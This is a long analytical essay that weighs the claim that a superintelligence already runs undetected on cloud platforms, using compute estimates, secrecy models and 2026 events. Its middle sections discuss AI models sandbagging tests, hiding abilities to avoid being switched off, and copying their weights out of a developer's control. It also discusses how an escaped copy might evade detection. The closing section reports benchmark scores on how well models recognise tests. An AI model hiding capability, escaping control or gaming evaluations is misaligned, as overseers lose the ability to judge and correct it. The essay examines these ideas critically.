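# The claim that a superintelligence is already running undetected on commercial cloud platforms

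## What the claim says and the different things people mean by it

The hidden superintelligence claim is that an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human is already running, undetected, on the computers of commercial cloud companies. It appears in essays, blog posts and forum threads, more often as a suspicion or a "what if" than as a flat assertion. People who raise it mean different things. Some suspect a secret company project, some a chatbot that hides its abilities, some a program that has escaped from its makers, and some a mind that nobody set out to build. Evidence against one of these versions may not count against the others.

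### The terms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counts social skills and general wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it excels in only one field. Bostrom's definition allows any hardware, whether one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. It also leaves open whether the system is conscious, although popular versions of the claim often assume that a hidden superintelligence is.

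Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding term than superintelligence. It refers to a system about as capable as humans across most intellectual work, though some writers define it so strictly that the two terms mean nearly the same thing. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, for instance, reserves the term for a system at least as good as the best human specialist at every cognitive task. Someone who suspects that "AGI is already here" may therefore mean something close to Bostrom's superintelligence or something much weaker.

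Present-day AI models are neural networks, which are very long calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers by running the network over huge amounts of data and correcting it repeatedly, which takes tens of thousands of specialist chips for a leading model. Inference means running the finished model, and each copy needs far less computing power than training does. The weights are stored in a large file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. DT Next's *AI hype* explains that a model's weights no longer change by the time anyone uses it, so the OpenAI model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had the same weights afterwards as before. An AI agent, meaning a model that takes many actions in sequence with software tools, can still write notes to a file and read them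 later, so it can build up memory without any change to its weights.

A cloud platform rents out computing in a company's data centers. NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines cloud computing as on-demand network access to a shared pool of servers, storage and other resources that a customer can take up and give back with minimal management effort. A customer can therefore rent a great many machines with little contact with the provider's staff. The companies that rent out the most computing, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. An existential risk is a risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out early or permanently loses most of its potential for a good future.

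### From a visit to Google to the cloud

The historian of technology George Dyson (2005) stated the suspicion early and with unusual care in *Turing's Cathedral*. Some Google engineers had invited him to visit, sixty years after the mathematician John von Neumann began raising money for his electronic computer. One of his hosts told him that the company was scanning books for an AI to read, and Dyson compared the place to a cathedral under construction.

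Dyson's argument starts from how computers find things. In von Neumann's design, each instruction specifies an exact location in memory, and one misplaced bit can halt the program. A living cell doesn't use such addresses. Its instructions amount to "do this with the next copy of that molecule which comes along", which makes it much more robust. A search engine adds something like the cell's method on top of the computer's, because it finds items by their content. Dyson expected that pieces of code, very simple ones at first, would then start to find and act on other pieces of code without any programmer specifying where or when. He also cited I. J. Good, Alan Turing's former assistant, who had argued in 1958 that a large enough machine with random initial connections would contain every network anyone would ever require. Nobody would have designed or launched an intelligence that arose this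 way.

Dyson thought a superintelligence would not reveal itself explicitly, because that "might spark a movement to pull the plug". He suggested some indirect signs to look for instead, and called the idea a "non-testable hypothesis, for now". He described Google as Turing's cathedral "awaiting its soul", and did not assert that a superintelligence already existed.

The remark about the plug is important in later versions of the claim because it gives believers a reason to expect silence. If a hidden AI would stay silent, silence is no evidence against one. But there would also be silence if no such AI existed, so the remark doesn't show that one does.

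A recent popular version of the claim, set in cloud data centers, comes from the blogger silverjaanus in *10.1 Distributed Consciousness*. The post followed Google's developer conference of May 2026, where the company showed many small specialized models in place of one large one. The blogger gives the ordinary explanation for this change, which is cost, and then speculates that a machine mind has split itself into thousands of fragments so that nobody can switch it off in one place. It supposedly keeps the load it adds to each server within normal fluctuation and takes its computing from Google's own products, which is supposed to explain why users meet usage limits more often and why chatbots have seemed distracted. The post illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it, since a company short of chips would have both problems anyway.

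A second post, by silverjaanus in *14.1 Would we know if AGI is already born?*, shows how easily different suspicions get combined. In it, the AGI hides its ability behind foolish mistakes, smuggles itself out of the data center, and spreads to other people's machines. These are separate claims, and each would leave different people unaware of what the AGI is doing.

### Four versions

The claim can mean that a company has built a superintelligence and is keeping it secret. "Undetected" then means "undisclosed", since the people who run the system know what they have, but the public, the company's rivals, most of the government and most of the company's staff do not. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects such secrecy to be the default once AGI arrives. Only leadership, security staff and a few isolated teams would know about the newest system, and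 only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether it could be trusted. The group guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability (one at the leading edge of what any known model can do) three to nine months after it first exists. It expects company leaders to lengthen that delay because they fear a public backlash, rivals racing harder, and being shut down. It also expects them to tell the White House, because a president who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down instead of treating the whistleblower as a traitor.

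The secret-project version of the claim requires the most hardware, because somebody has to train the system. The computing need not be hidden, since the company can own the machines or rent them lawfully, and the data center's staff can see them running at full capacity without learning what they are for. The secret would get out through people, such as a whistleblower, a spy or an employee who talks. AI Futures Project compares this to the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The group also names a technical exception to its forecast. If AGI turned out to need constant learning from millions of customer interactions, its training would be hard to conceal. These are predictions about what companies would do, not reports that any company has done it. A company with a lead of three to nine months could have a better model than the public has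 seen, but it could have a superintelligence only if its internal progress over those months was extraordinary.

A chatbot could hide how capable it is even though its developer, testers and millions of users all know it exists and pay for the machines it runs on. It would need no extra hardware. Researchers use the terms "strategic underperformance" and "sandbagging" for a model doing worse on a test than it could because a low score serves some end. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has voiced a suspicion of this kind. Such a model would be exposed by a test that draws out more ability than the usual ones, a study of its internal computation, or a strong performance when it had no reason to expect grading. Foolish mistakes, which silverjaanus mentions as a possible ruse, are poor evidence because a model with nothing to hide makes them too. The well-known example is ChatGPT's failure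 to count the letter r in "strawberry".

An escaped copy is a copy of a model's weights that runs outside the developer's control. For it to stay undetected, the developer must not know that it left, or at least where it went. The cloud operator must not know what its customer is really running, and if the copy steals capacity instead of renting it, the customers who pay for that capacity must not notice either. The copy needs hardware only for inference, which costs much less than training but still a considerable amount. silverjaanus sets out the usual objections fairly. A leading model fills several terabytes, which would take about three days to download on a fast home connection. It has to run on chips placed side by side because parts of the calculation need results from other parts. If it were spread over phones and televisions around the world, a sentence that takes a second to generate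 in a server room would take hours, and the devices would get noticeably hot.

To be of any use to itself, an escaped copy has to run in a proper data center, on machines that somebody owns, meters and bills for. A large outgoing transfer, an unexplained load, an unpaid invoice or a customer whose identity does not check out could each expose it. The blogger replies that people guard only the exits they can imagine and that models can be compressed, by one calculation a hundredfold, but concedes that compression removes most of a model's general knowledge. Escaping also does not make a model any smarter, since the copy has the same weights as the original. The copy could be a superintelligence only if the original already was one, and the developer had overlooked or concealed that, or if the copy trained itself further after leaving, for which it would still need training hardware.

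Dyson's version is an unplanned mind, and the novelist Vernor Vinge's networks that "wake up" are another example. Nobody would know about such a mind, including the engineers who maintain the machines. It would need no hardware of its own, because its thinking would consist of the ordinary traffic among programs that people run for other reasons. It is hard to say what would expose it, since there would be no file of weights, owner, invoice or whistleblower to find. The best evidence one could hope for is large-scale coordinated behavior that investigators can't trace to any person or program.

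That makes the unplanned mind the hardest version to refute, and also the one that explains the least about how it works. Good argues that a big random machine contains every useful network, but those networks still have to be found and put to use. In today's models, training finds them by correcting the weights after every error. In Dyson's account, the nearest equivalent to training is the public, whose searches mark out the meaningful paths, but he doesn't estimate how much intelligence this could select for, or how fast. silverjaanus combines this origin (the system "has emerged") with the stealing and hiding of an escaped copy, without asking whether a mind made of ordinary traffic would have anything to steal.

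### Superintelligence in plain sight

Some people who say superintelligence is already here don't mean a hidden system. The economics writer Noah Smith made this kind of argument in 2026, in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*. He argues that computers far exceeded humans in memory and speed before modern AI, but lacked language, concepts and the ability to recognize loose patterns. AI models have now supplied these at roughly human level. In his view, the combination can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and be expert in every subject at once, which no person can do.

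He admits that AI's abilities are "jagged", with humans still ahead at some things, but answers that human abilities are jagged too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people and rabbits have finer hearing, yet humans took over the planet. He bets that AI could take control of Earth today if it had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and an AI production chain that ran without people.

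Smith's argument fails by Bostrom's definition, whose list of fields includes general wisdom and social skills. Smith himself thinks AI may never get much better than the most thoughtful humans at judgment, such as deciding where to eat or which films are good. If we use the word in Smith's way, a superintelligence already exists, but readers could look up every fact offered in support. His position, even if true, would therefore not support the claim that a superintelligence is running undetected.

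OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a related remark on a podcast in 2026, saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity". A rebuttal in DT Next argues that the singularity, as Vinge described it in 1993, requires machines that exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves, whereas today's models help to improve AI only within training and engineering loops that people start. The rebuttal also rejects the comparison between human and machine intelligence, because the two do not lie on a single scale. That may be right, but it does not affect Bostrom's definition, which only compares how well humans and machines perform in each field.

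Another plain-sight argument is that humanity has lived with a superintelligence for centuries, in the form of markets. A market produces far more than the same people could without one, its output grows exponentially, and no participant knows everything involved in making even a pencil. The obvious reply is that trade is a very narrow channel for thought. Fifteen housecats have roughly as many synapses between them as one person, but they could not learn algebra by bartering with each other. Whether or not markets count as a superintelligence, they are well known, so they are not an undetected one.

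### Three hard cases

A recommendation algorithm that decides which video a person sees next has several of the features that make the claim of a hidden superintelligence sound familiar. It runs in data centers, handles more data than any human could, and influences many people who give it no thought, and its own engineers may be unable to say why it made a particular choice. It is not a superintelligence, because it works in only one field, ranking videos, and cannot design an experiment or hold a conversation. A narrow program like this can cause serious harm on its own, though people sometimes take such harm as a sign of something more intelligent behind it.

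A large corporation is harder to rule out. It can build an airliner, which no individual can, and it pursues goals over decades. Bostrom grants that companies and the scientific community perform tasks beyond any single human, but says they are not superintelligences by his definition. One reason to agree is that they are slow. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion of his later book, observes that companies, governments and academic fields move notably slowly relative to the people in them, and that ten people working in parallel may do a job only a bit faster than one. Another reason is that even a company's best idea has to come from a person.

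The exclusion applies to corporations as they exist now, made up of people who communicate by talking and writing. Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, allows for a collective superintelligence if enough separate reasoners were coordinated well enough, and his earlier definition explicitly allows for a network of computers. These definitions therefore don't rule out an unplanned mind, but defenders of the idea have to show that the parts are in fact coordinated.

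An unreleased laboratory model is the hardest of the three to assess, because it could be a superintelligence and outsiders have only fragments of evidence to judge by. One such fragment appeared in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and credited the crucial steps to the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he posted files for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and described a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages that he considered unreadable. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

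Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement matches the famous problem. Reviewers still had to check that when the news broke. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as "98 or 99 percent certain" that the result was accurate.

If Maynard is right, an AI has done something in mathematics that the best humans failed to do for more than a century and a half. That would still meet Bostrom's standard in only one field, when the standard requires "practically every" field. Mathematics also differs from general wisdom and social skill in that a machine can check each step. The proof makes it more believable that a laboratory could have a broader system. Showing that it does would require results from many different fields and an explanation of why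 the staff who published this proof kept quiet about the rest.

### What has to be true

Taken apart, the suspicion rests on four premises:

1. A superintelligence came to exist.
2. It runs on commercial hardware, and the people who operate the hardware have not noticed.
3. It wants to stay hidden, and it can.
4. It endangers humanity.

In the third premise, "wants" means that the system has a goal that disclosure would threaten, and that it acts accordingly. The word does not imply feelings.

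The versions depend on different premises. The secret-project version barely needs the second and third, because the operators know about the system and hide it themselves. The version in which a model pretends to be less capable than it is depends almost entirely on the third, because the model runs on its developer's machines with everyone's approval. The escaped-copy version is only as plausible as the second premise. The version in which a mind arises unplanned is weakest on the first.

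The hidden claim proper consists of the first three premises together, and its probability is therefore a product:

P(claim) = P(exists) × P(unnoticed, if it exists) × P(stays hidden, if it exists unnoticed)

The later factors are conditional on the first, and many arguments for the claim go wrong here. A real superintelligence might be very good at hiding, as silverjaanus insists, and someone could reasonably put the last two factors close to 1, but the product would still be no larger than P(exists). A reader who gives existence one chance in a hundred, and is certain that such a system could hide perfectly, should give the whole claim one chance in a hundred. A 2024 thread on the forum LessWrong, *agi fermi paradox*, includes hidden AGI among the possible reasons nobody has met one, and a reply says instead that people had not yet managed to build it. How well the system could hide has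 no bearing on which explanation is correct.

The fourth premise does not follow from the other three, and Dyson's essay contains a counterexample. Dyson suspected that the real sign of a true AI would be a circle of cheerful, contented, well-nourished people around it, in gradual and mutually beneficial contact with "a growing something else". In that scenario, a superintelligence runs unnoticed on a company's machines and keeps quiet to avoid being switched off, and nobody is harmed. The scenario may be unlikely, but it is consistent, which is enough to show that the inference fails. Concealment alone is also weak evidence of hostility, because a friendly system that needed to keep running to be useful would have the same reason to keep quiet as an unfriendly one.

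How benign this picture is depends on what counts as harm. Dyson closes with a line from the science fiction writer Simon Ings, in which machines become too complex and efficient for people to control, and do so so smoothly that "only a fool or a prophet would have dared complain". The people in this scenario are alive and well fed, but they no longer decide what happens to them. Someone who thinks self-government is a large part of humanity's potential could call that an existential catastrophe under the second half of the definition, while someone who cares mainly about welfare could call it a success. Finding the machine would not settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

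A person can also reject the claim that a superintelligence is already running undetected and still think AI poses an existential risk. Most arguments for that risk are about systems that people expect to build, and don't depend on a hidden one existing now.

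## Could a superintelligence have come into existence unnoticed?

Anyone who thinks a superintelligence already exists needs to explain where it came from. It might have arisen by itself in computer networks, come out of a secret project, emerged unexpectedly from a known training run, or developed from an existing AI that improved itself. All of these require computing power, and the world's data centers contain an enormous amount of it, which is probably the main reason the idea seems plausible at first.

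### Spare hardware

Computing work is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many FLOP per second a computer would need to match the brain at its tasks. He consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods. He gave most weight to estimating the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what the brain does, which produced a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Another method starts with the computation artificial systems use to imitate part of the brain, such as part of the visual system, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not enough, and that there was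 a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 was needed. He also warned that the science is very far from settled.

An AI chip can sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second during training, so a cluster of 100,000 chips can sustain about 4 × 10^19. On Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for a human brain, the cluster has the raw computing power of 40,000 brains, and the largest cloud companies own far more chips than that. The uncertainty is huge. The cluster would match four million brains if a brain needs only 10^13 FLOP per second, but a twenty-fifth of one brain if it needs 10^21.

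Even if the generous figures are right, computing power alone does not produce a superintelligence. Carlsmith's estimate assumes that the computer has enough memory to keep the processors busy and the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. In 2020, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or 400 brains' worth on the central estimate, but it only ran the programs its users gave it. Similarly, a neural network with random weights produces meaningless text, even though it uses as many FLOP per word as the same network does after training.

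The answer depends on training, which takes far more computation than running the trained system. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times the roughly 10^10 FLOP it takes to classify a picture.

A better version of the spare-hardware argument is about learning. A person becomes a competent adult in about thirty years, or 10^9 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP per second, that is 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $1.4 million on chips rented at $2 an hour. So if someone found a program that learned as efficiently as a child, they could train a human-level mind on a budget that no cloud company would find unusual. I think this is the strongest argument for a cheap hidden origin.

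No researcher has published such a program, though. A child also doesn't start from nothing, because evolution shaped the brain it is born with. A human-level mind would still fall short of a superintelligence.

### Networks that wake up

Of all the versions of this claim, the one in which a superintelligence arises unplanned depends most on spare hardware, because such a mind would have little else to draw on. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed large computer networks "and their associated users" among the things that might wake up as a superhuman intelligence. He thought that better networks and interfaces were already raising human intelligence, mostly without their developers realizing it. He also thought this was probably easier than building an AI from scratch, because the human part of the system comes with the hardest problems already solved. If networks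 spread into enough everyday devices, it might look as though everything people had made woke up at once.

Being spread across many machines would explain why nobody noticed a superintelligence, but not how its parts came to think together. Nothing like training acts on a commercial data center's traffic as a whole. Engineers work against this by building networks to deliver messages unaltered and by isolating customers' programs from one another. Some programs there do learn, such as recommendation systems, but each learns the task its owners set.

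Another difficulty is that much of the intelligence in Vinge's network belongs to its users, so what wakes up may be closer to a very well-connected society than to a machine hiding from people.

Vinge didn't think hardware alone was enough to produce a superintelligence. He expected many false starts with the software, and described a possible future in which computers become very powerful but no superintelligence ever emerges. He thought that if one did emerge, it would set off runaway improvement, and the human era could be over within a month or two, perhaps within days. Anyone who relies on Vinge's account of how a superintelligence could arise, but says the world has carried on as before, has to explain why that runaway improvement didn't happen.

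### What a training run takes

Every AI known to be good at many different things came out of deliberate training, and we can estimate what that involves. Suppose a run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second:

- Combined speed: 100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second
- Time: 5 × 10^26 ÷ 4 × 10^19 = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days
- Cost at $2 per chip-hour: 100,000 × 3,472 hours × $2 = about $694 million

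These are round figures for illustration. The speed is about 40 percent of the peak of Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, and newer chips would finish sooner. The price covers only rented time on existing machines, not salaries, data or failed experiments. Carlsmith quotes a 2020 estimate that a leading system could take a month of computing and $100 million. The largest runs of late 2026 may well be bigger than this example. Doubling either the size of the run or the hourly price doubles the bill.

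Several groups would have to know about a run like this. Executives have to approve the money, and engineers have to watch the run for months and restart it when chips fail. Other staff prepare the data, and the data center's owner has to supply the space and power. But most of these people would know only that a large run was under way, which is normal. The people who test the finished model would be the ones to learn that it was a superintelligence, and there could be far fewer of them.

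### A secret project

That difference is the best argument for a secret project. Apollo Research, an organization that studies AI risks, argued it carefully in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Companies use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, with little outside oversight. If a company used such a system to speed up its own AI research, the system's abilities could grow far beyond what the public knew. The report warns that this could happen but doesn't claim that any company has done it.

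In a popular version of the argument, *Risk Spectrum for Undisclosed AGI Development and Deployment*, Blindfayth (2025) goes further, arguing that few rules require anyone to disclose a training run, that wealthy states can build data centers quietly, and that anyone who gained a decisive military advantage would have a reason to hide it. LessWrong's moderators rejected the post as probably machine-written, and its probabilities are not based on any calculation. The incentives it describes are real enough. Its historical examples are less helpful because they include secrets that later became public, such as the Manhattan Project and Room 641A, a US surveillance room in a telephone company's building that a technician exposed.

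The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to put numbers on secrecy. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modeled a conspiracy as a group in which each member has a small chance of exposing it, by accident or on purpose, in any given period. He writes the formula out in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. For a constant number of insiders N, each with a chance p of exposing the secret per year, the probability that it is out after t years is:

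L(t) = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The answer depends heavily on p. Grimes estimated p from scandals that had come to light, and his low figure was about four in a million per person per year. The table applies the formula to that rate and to two higher ones.

| Yearly chance that one insider exposes it | 3,000 insiders, after 1 year | 3,000 insiders, after 5 years | 50 insiders, after 5 years |
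|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23% | 73% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 99% | 22% |

At Grimes's low leak rate, three thousand people would probably keep a secret for decades, although people often cite him as showing that large conspiracies can't last. His formula is evidence against a secret AI project only if AI company staff are much more likely to leak than that rate implies.

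The model also treats leaks as independent, although one person who speaks up can encourage others or frighten them into silence. It assumes that a leak exposes the secret, when people might simply not believe it. Estimating p from exposed scandals leaves out any still hidden, which probably makes secrecy look harder than it is. The formula also uses a probability where it needs a rate, so the one-year figure can never exceed 63 percent, even with a million insiders who are likely to talk. In his *Correction* (2016), Grimes fixed equations that held only while the number of insiders stayed constant, and said that his conclusions, which assumed a constant number, were unaffected.

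Reports from 2026 suggest that AI companies have trouble keeping internal information secret. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* cited a leak involving Mythos, then an unreleased Anthropic model, as a sign that the company's security was inadequate. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. In October, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #192* that friendly hackers had got into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service on which both Anthropic and OpenAI do much of their work. The same issue covered OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers and linked to interviews with fired employees.

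All this suggests a leak rate well above four in a million. We can't work out the rate from it, because we see only the secrets that got out. A few dozen people with a strong reason to keep quiet could still keep a secret for a year or two. It would be much harder for a company to keep a superintelligence secret while using it widely, because each new use involves more people.

Companies also have a commercial reason to announce new models. Google announced its Gemini 4 Carbon model in October 2026, before the public could use it. A superintelligence might change that incentive, as Blindfayth argues, but a company would have to recognize that it had one before acting differently.

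A government could impose stricter secrecy than a company can, but it would still need the chips. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put the US advantage over China in computing power at about tenfold, and the resulting lead in model capabilities at about seven months. A secret state program with less computing power than the leading companies would therefore normally be behind them. To be far ahead, it would need a better method that the companies had missed.

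### A jump during a known run

Perhaps a routine training run produced a far more capable system than its operators expected, and nobody was keeping a secret. Vinge imagined the researchers protesting afterwards: "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters".

Small neural networks sometimes gain a skill abruptly. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI described grokking, in which a network learning simple arithmetic first memorizes its examples and then, much later in training, rather suddenly starts solving new ones. An unexpected jump in a single skill is therefore plausible. But a superintelligence would need large gains in practically every field, and all of them would have to go unnoticed.

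The closest thing to such a surprise in a leading model is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alpöge announced on November 20, 2026. Outside checks have removed the main doubt about the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of formal mathematics, certified the statement and the proof the next day. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted their reasons in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). Specialists had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code, and several separate programs checked the proof.

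The page count of 250,000 was wrong. Alpöge said it had been a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines within a week of the announcement.

The certification covers the classical hypothesis but not the more general one that Alpöge also claims. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Maynard's view that no human yet fully understands the argument. According to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided in early December whether to award its $1 million prize for the problem. The prize's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

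The proof surprised experts. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had expected the problem to stand until 2035, and that in October the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested humans and AI might solve it by 2050. Before the full proof, OpenAI had announced a proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis on October 6, and an unreleased version of Claude had improved a related bound from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating still called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" than the October result, in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

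Expert forecasts can be badly wrong about what the next model will do, which makes the jump scenario more plausible. But the rest of the story suggests that a jump would be noticed. Alpöge was using the model and saw at once what it had done. He found the proof late on November 15 and published it five days later, after a delay connected with Anthropic's stock market debut. He had supplied the starting point, a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, and a substitute for the step that didn't carry over. Hindustan Times reported that Claude worked out how long the resulting chain of transformations had to be. The model needed a skilled mathematician to steer it, so it could not have produced the result without his knowing.

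A general jump in ability would go unnoticed only if the model hid it during testing or its developers tested very little. Developers have commercial reasons to find out what an expensive model can do. They also track how well it predicts text during training, although those predictions can improve gradually while a particular skill appears suddenly.

### A system that improves itself

An existing AI might instead have made itself smarter after its developers finished testing it. I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each version would be better at producing the next. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* gives a limited example. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, without studying human games,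 and within days could beat earlier versions that had defeated the best human players.

Go is an unusually favorable case. Each game ends in a win or a loss, so the results show whether a change to the program helped. There is no equally quick test for wisdom, or for whether a research question is a good choice. According to the article, people still set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes count as progress, which is why a model behind ChatGPT hasn't quietly coded itself into superintelligence. The article described the systems of late 2025, but Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported much the same in the summer of 2026.

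Another obstacle is physical, because a running model's weights stay fixed and making it smarter takes another training run, as DT Next points out. An AI could improve the software around itself with much less computing power, for instance by writing better tools or keeping better notes. It is uncertain how much these improvements alone could achieve, but they probably couldn't turn a model with serious gaps in its judgment into one that exceeds the best humans at nearly everything.

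In the more credible version of the self-improvement story, the AI works inside its developer. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in October 2025 that the field had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". A model that writes much of the training code could make its successor far stronger than anyone had planned, using chips the company had already set aside. But the successor would come out of a training run that people knew about, and they would test it. That makes it the same as the jump scenario, and it is just as hard to explain how the successor would go unnoticed.

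### The known frontier in late 2026

How unlikely it is that a superintelligence came into existence unnoticed depends on how far the best known systems are from superintelligence. By November 2026 the leading models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi noted in *AI #195* that the two models were level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. AI had helped solve hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems since September.

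The models' weaknesses were just as noticeable. Zvi described them as still remarkably bad at writing. In *AI #197*, he judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and said he mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Outlook India summarizes, found that general-purpose systems could solve advanced scientific problems but still made basic errors in multi-step projects and produced false information. The report came out before the autumn's models, so some of those errors may be less common now.

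The overall trend looks steady. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year, which is fast but in line with the trend. The index shows that no known model has suddenly moved far ahead of the rest, but it covers only models that outsiders can measure, so it can't rule out a hidden one. Because it averages many tests, it can also miss a large jump in one field, such as the one in mathematics that autumn.

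Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". His post, which TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes at length, doesn't support the claim that a superintelligence is already running undetected, because Wang says that gaps remain before models greatly surpass humanity in every field. He thinks these gaps are now in "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation" rather than in intelligence. Wang runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, so he is informed but has a stake in the question. Others reject his view entirely, including the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams quotes as saying that there is no risk of superintelligence coming at all.

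If Wang is right, the remaining work is particularly hard to do in secret. Know-how in medicine or manufacturing comes from hospitals and factories, and experiments need laboratories, materials and people. A hidden system would have needed access to all of these without raising suspicion outside a small circle. If he is wrong and the models still lack intelligence, a hidden superintelligence would be further ahead of the known systems than he supposes.

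Zvi thought in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not. As a rough estimate that favors the claim, suppose a superintelligence is only one year beyond the known frontier. That is still longer than the three to nine months that the AI Futures Project guesses companies typically keep a new capability to themselves.

Gaining a year's lead through computing power alone would be very expensive. If ten times the computing is worth seven months, as the comparison between the US and China suggests, a year's lead takes about fifty times as much. In the example above, that means five million chips and about $35 billion for one run. The seven-month figure is crude because Chinese companies can learn from released American models, which may make their lack of chips look like less of a handicap than it is. If ten times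 the computing is worth fourteen months, the cost falls to about $5 billion, which a large company could afford but could hardly spend without its finance department and chip suppliers noticing.

A much more efficient training method would avoid these costs, and nobody can rule one out. But its discoverers would have had to find it before several well-funded rivals that were using their own AI models to look for it, and then keep it secret from them. They could possibly have gained a lead of some months in one or two fields this way, but it is very unlikely that they built a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

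The gap between known AI systems and a superintelligence was wider when many people first voiced the suspicion. In November 2025, the research group METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete, with a 50% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 42 minutes. A superintelligence already hiding then would have had to be much further ahead of every known system than one that appeared in late 2026.

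## Could a known AI model be hiding how capable it is?

On July 3, 2025, the podcaster Joe Rogan told Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, "If I was an AI, I would hide my abilities." Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan’s Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI* quotes Yampolskiy as answering, "We would not know." He added that some people think AI systems are already pretending to be dumber than they are while people slowly come to depend on them and give up control. Al-Sibai's *Expert Says AI Systems May Be Hiding Their True Capabilities* treats this as Yampolskiy's own view, but the fuller quotation doesn't make clear whether he was endorsing it or describing what others believe. Neither article mentions any evidence that it is happening.

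The suspicion needs four things to be true:

1. The model can tell when people are testing it.
2. A low score serves some goal that the model has.
3. The model can hold back consistently.
4. Testers can't draw the hidden ability out.

The argument wouldn't need the first premise if the model held back all the time, but the model would then have to hold back in millions of ordinary conversations as well.

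### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize a test. To measure it, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models from three companies up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured the model's performance. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and each company's newest model beat its older ones.

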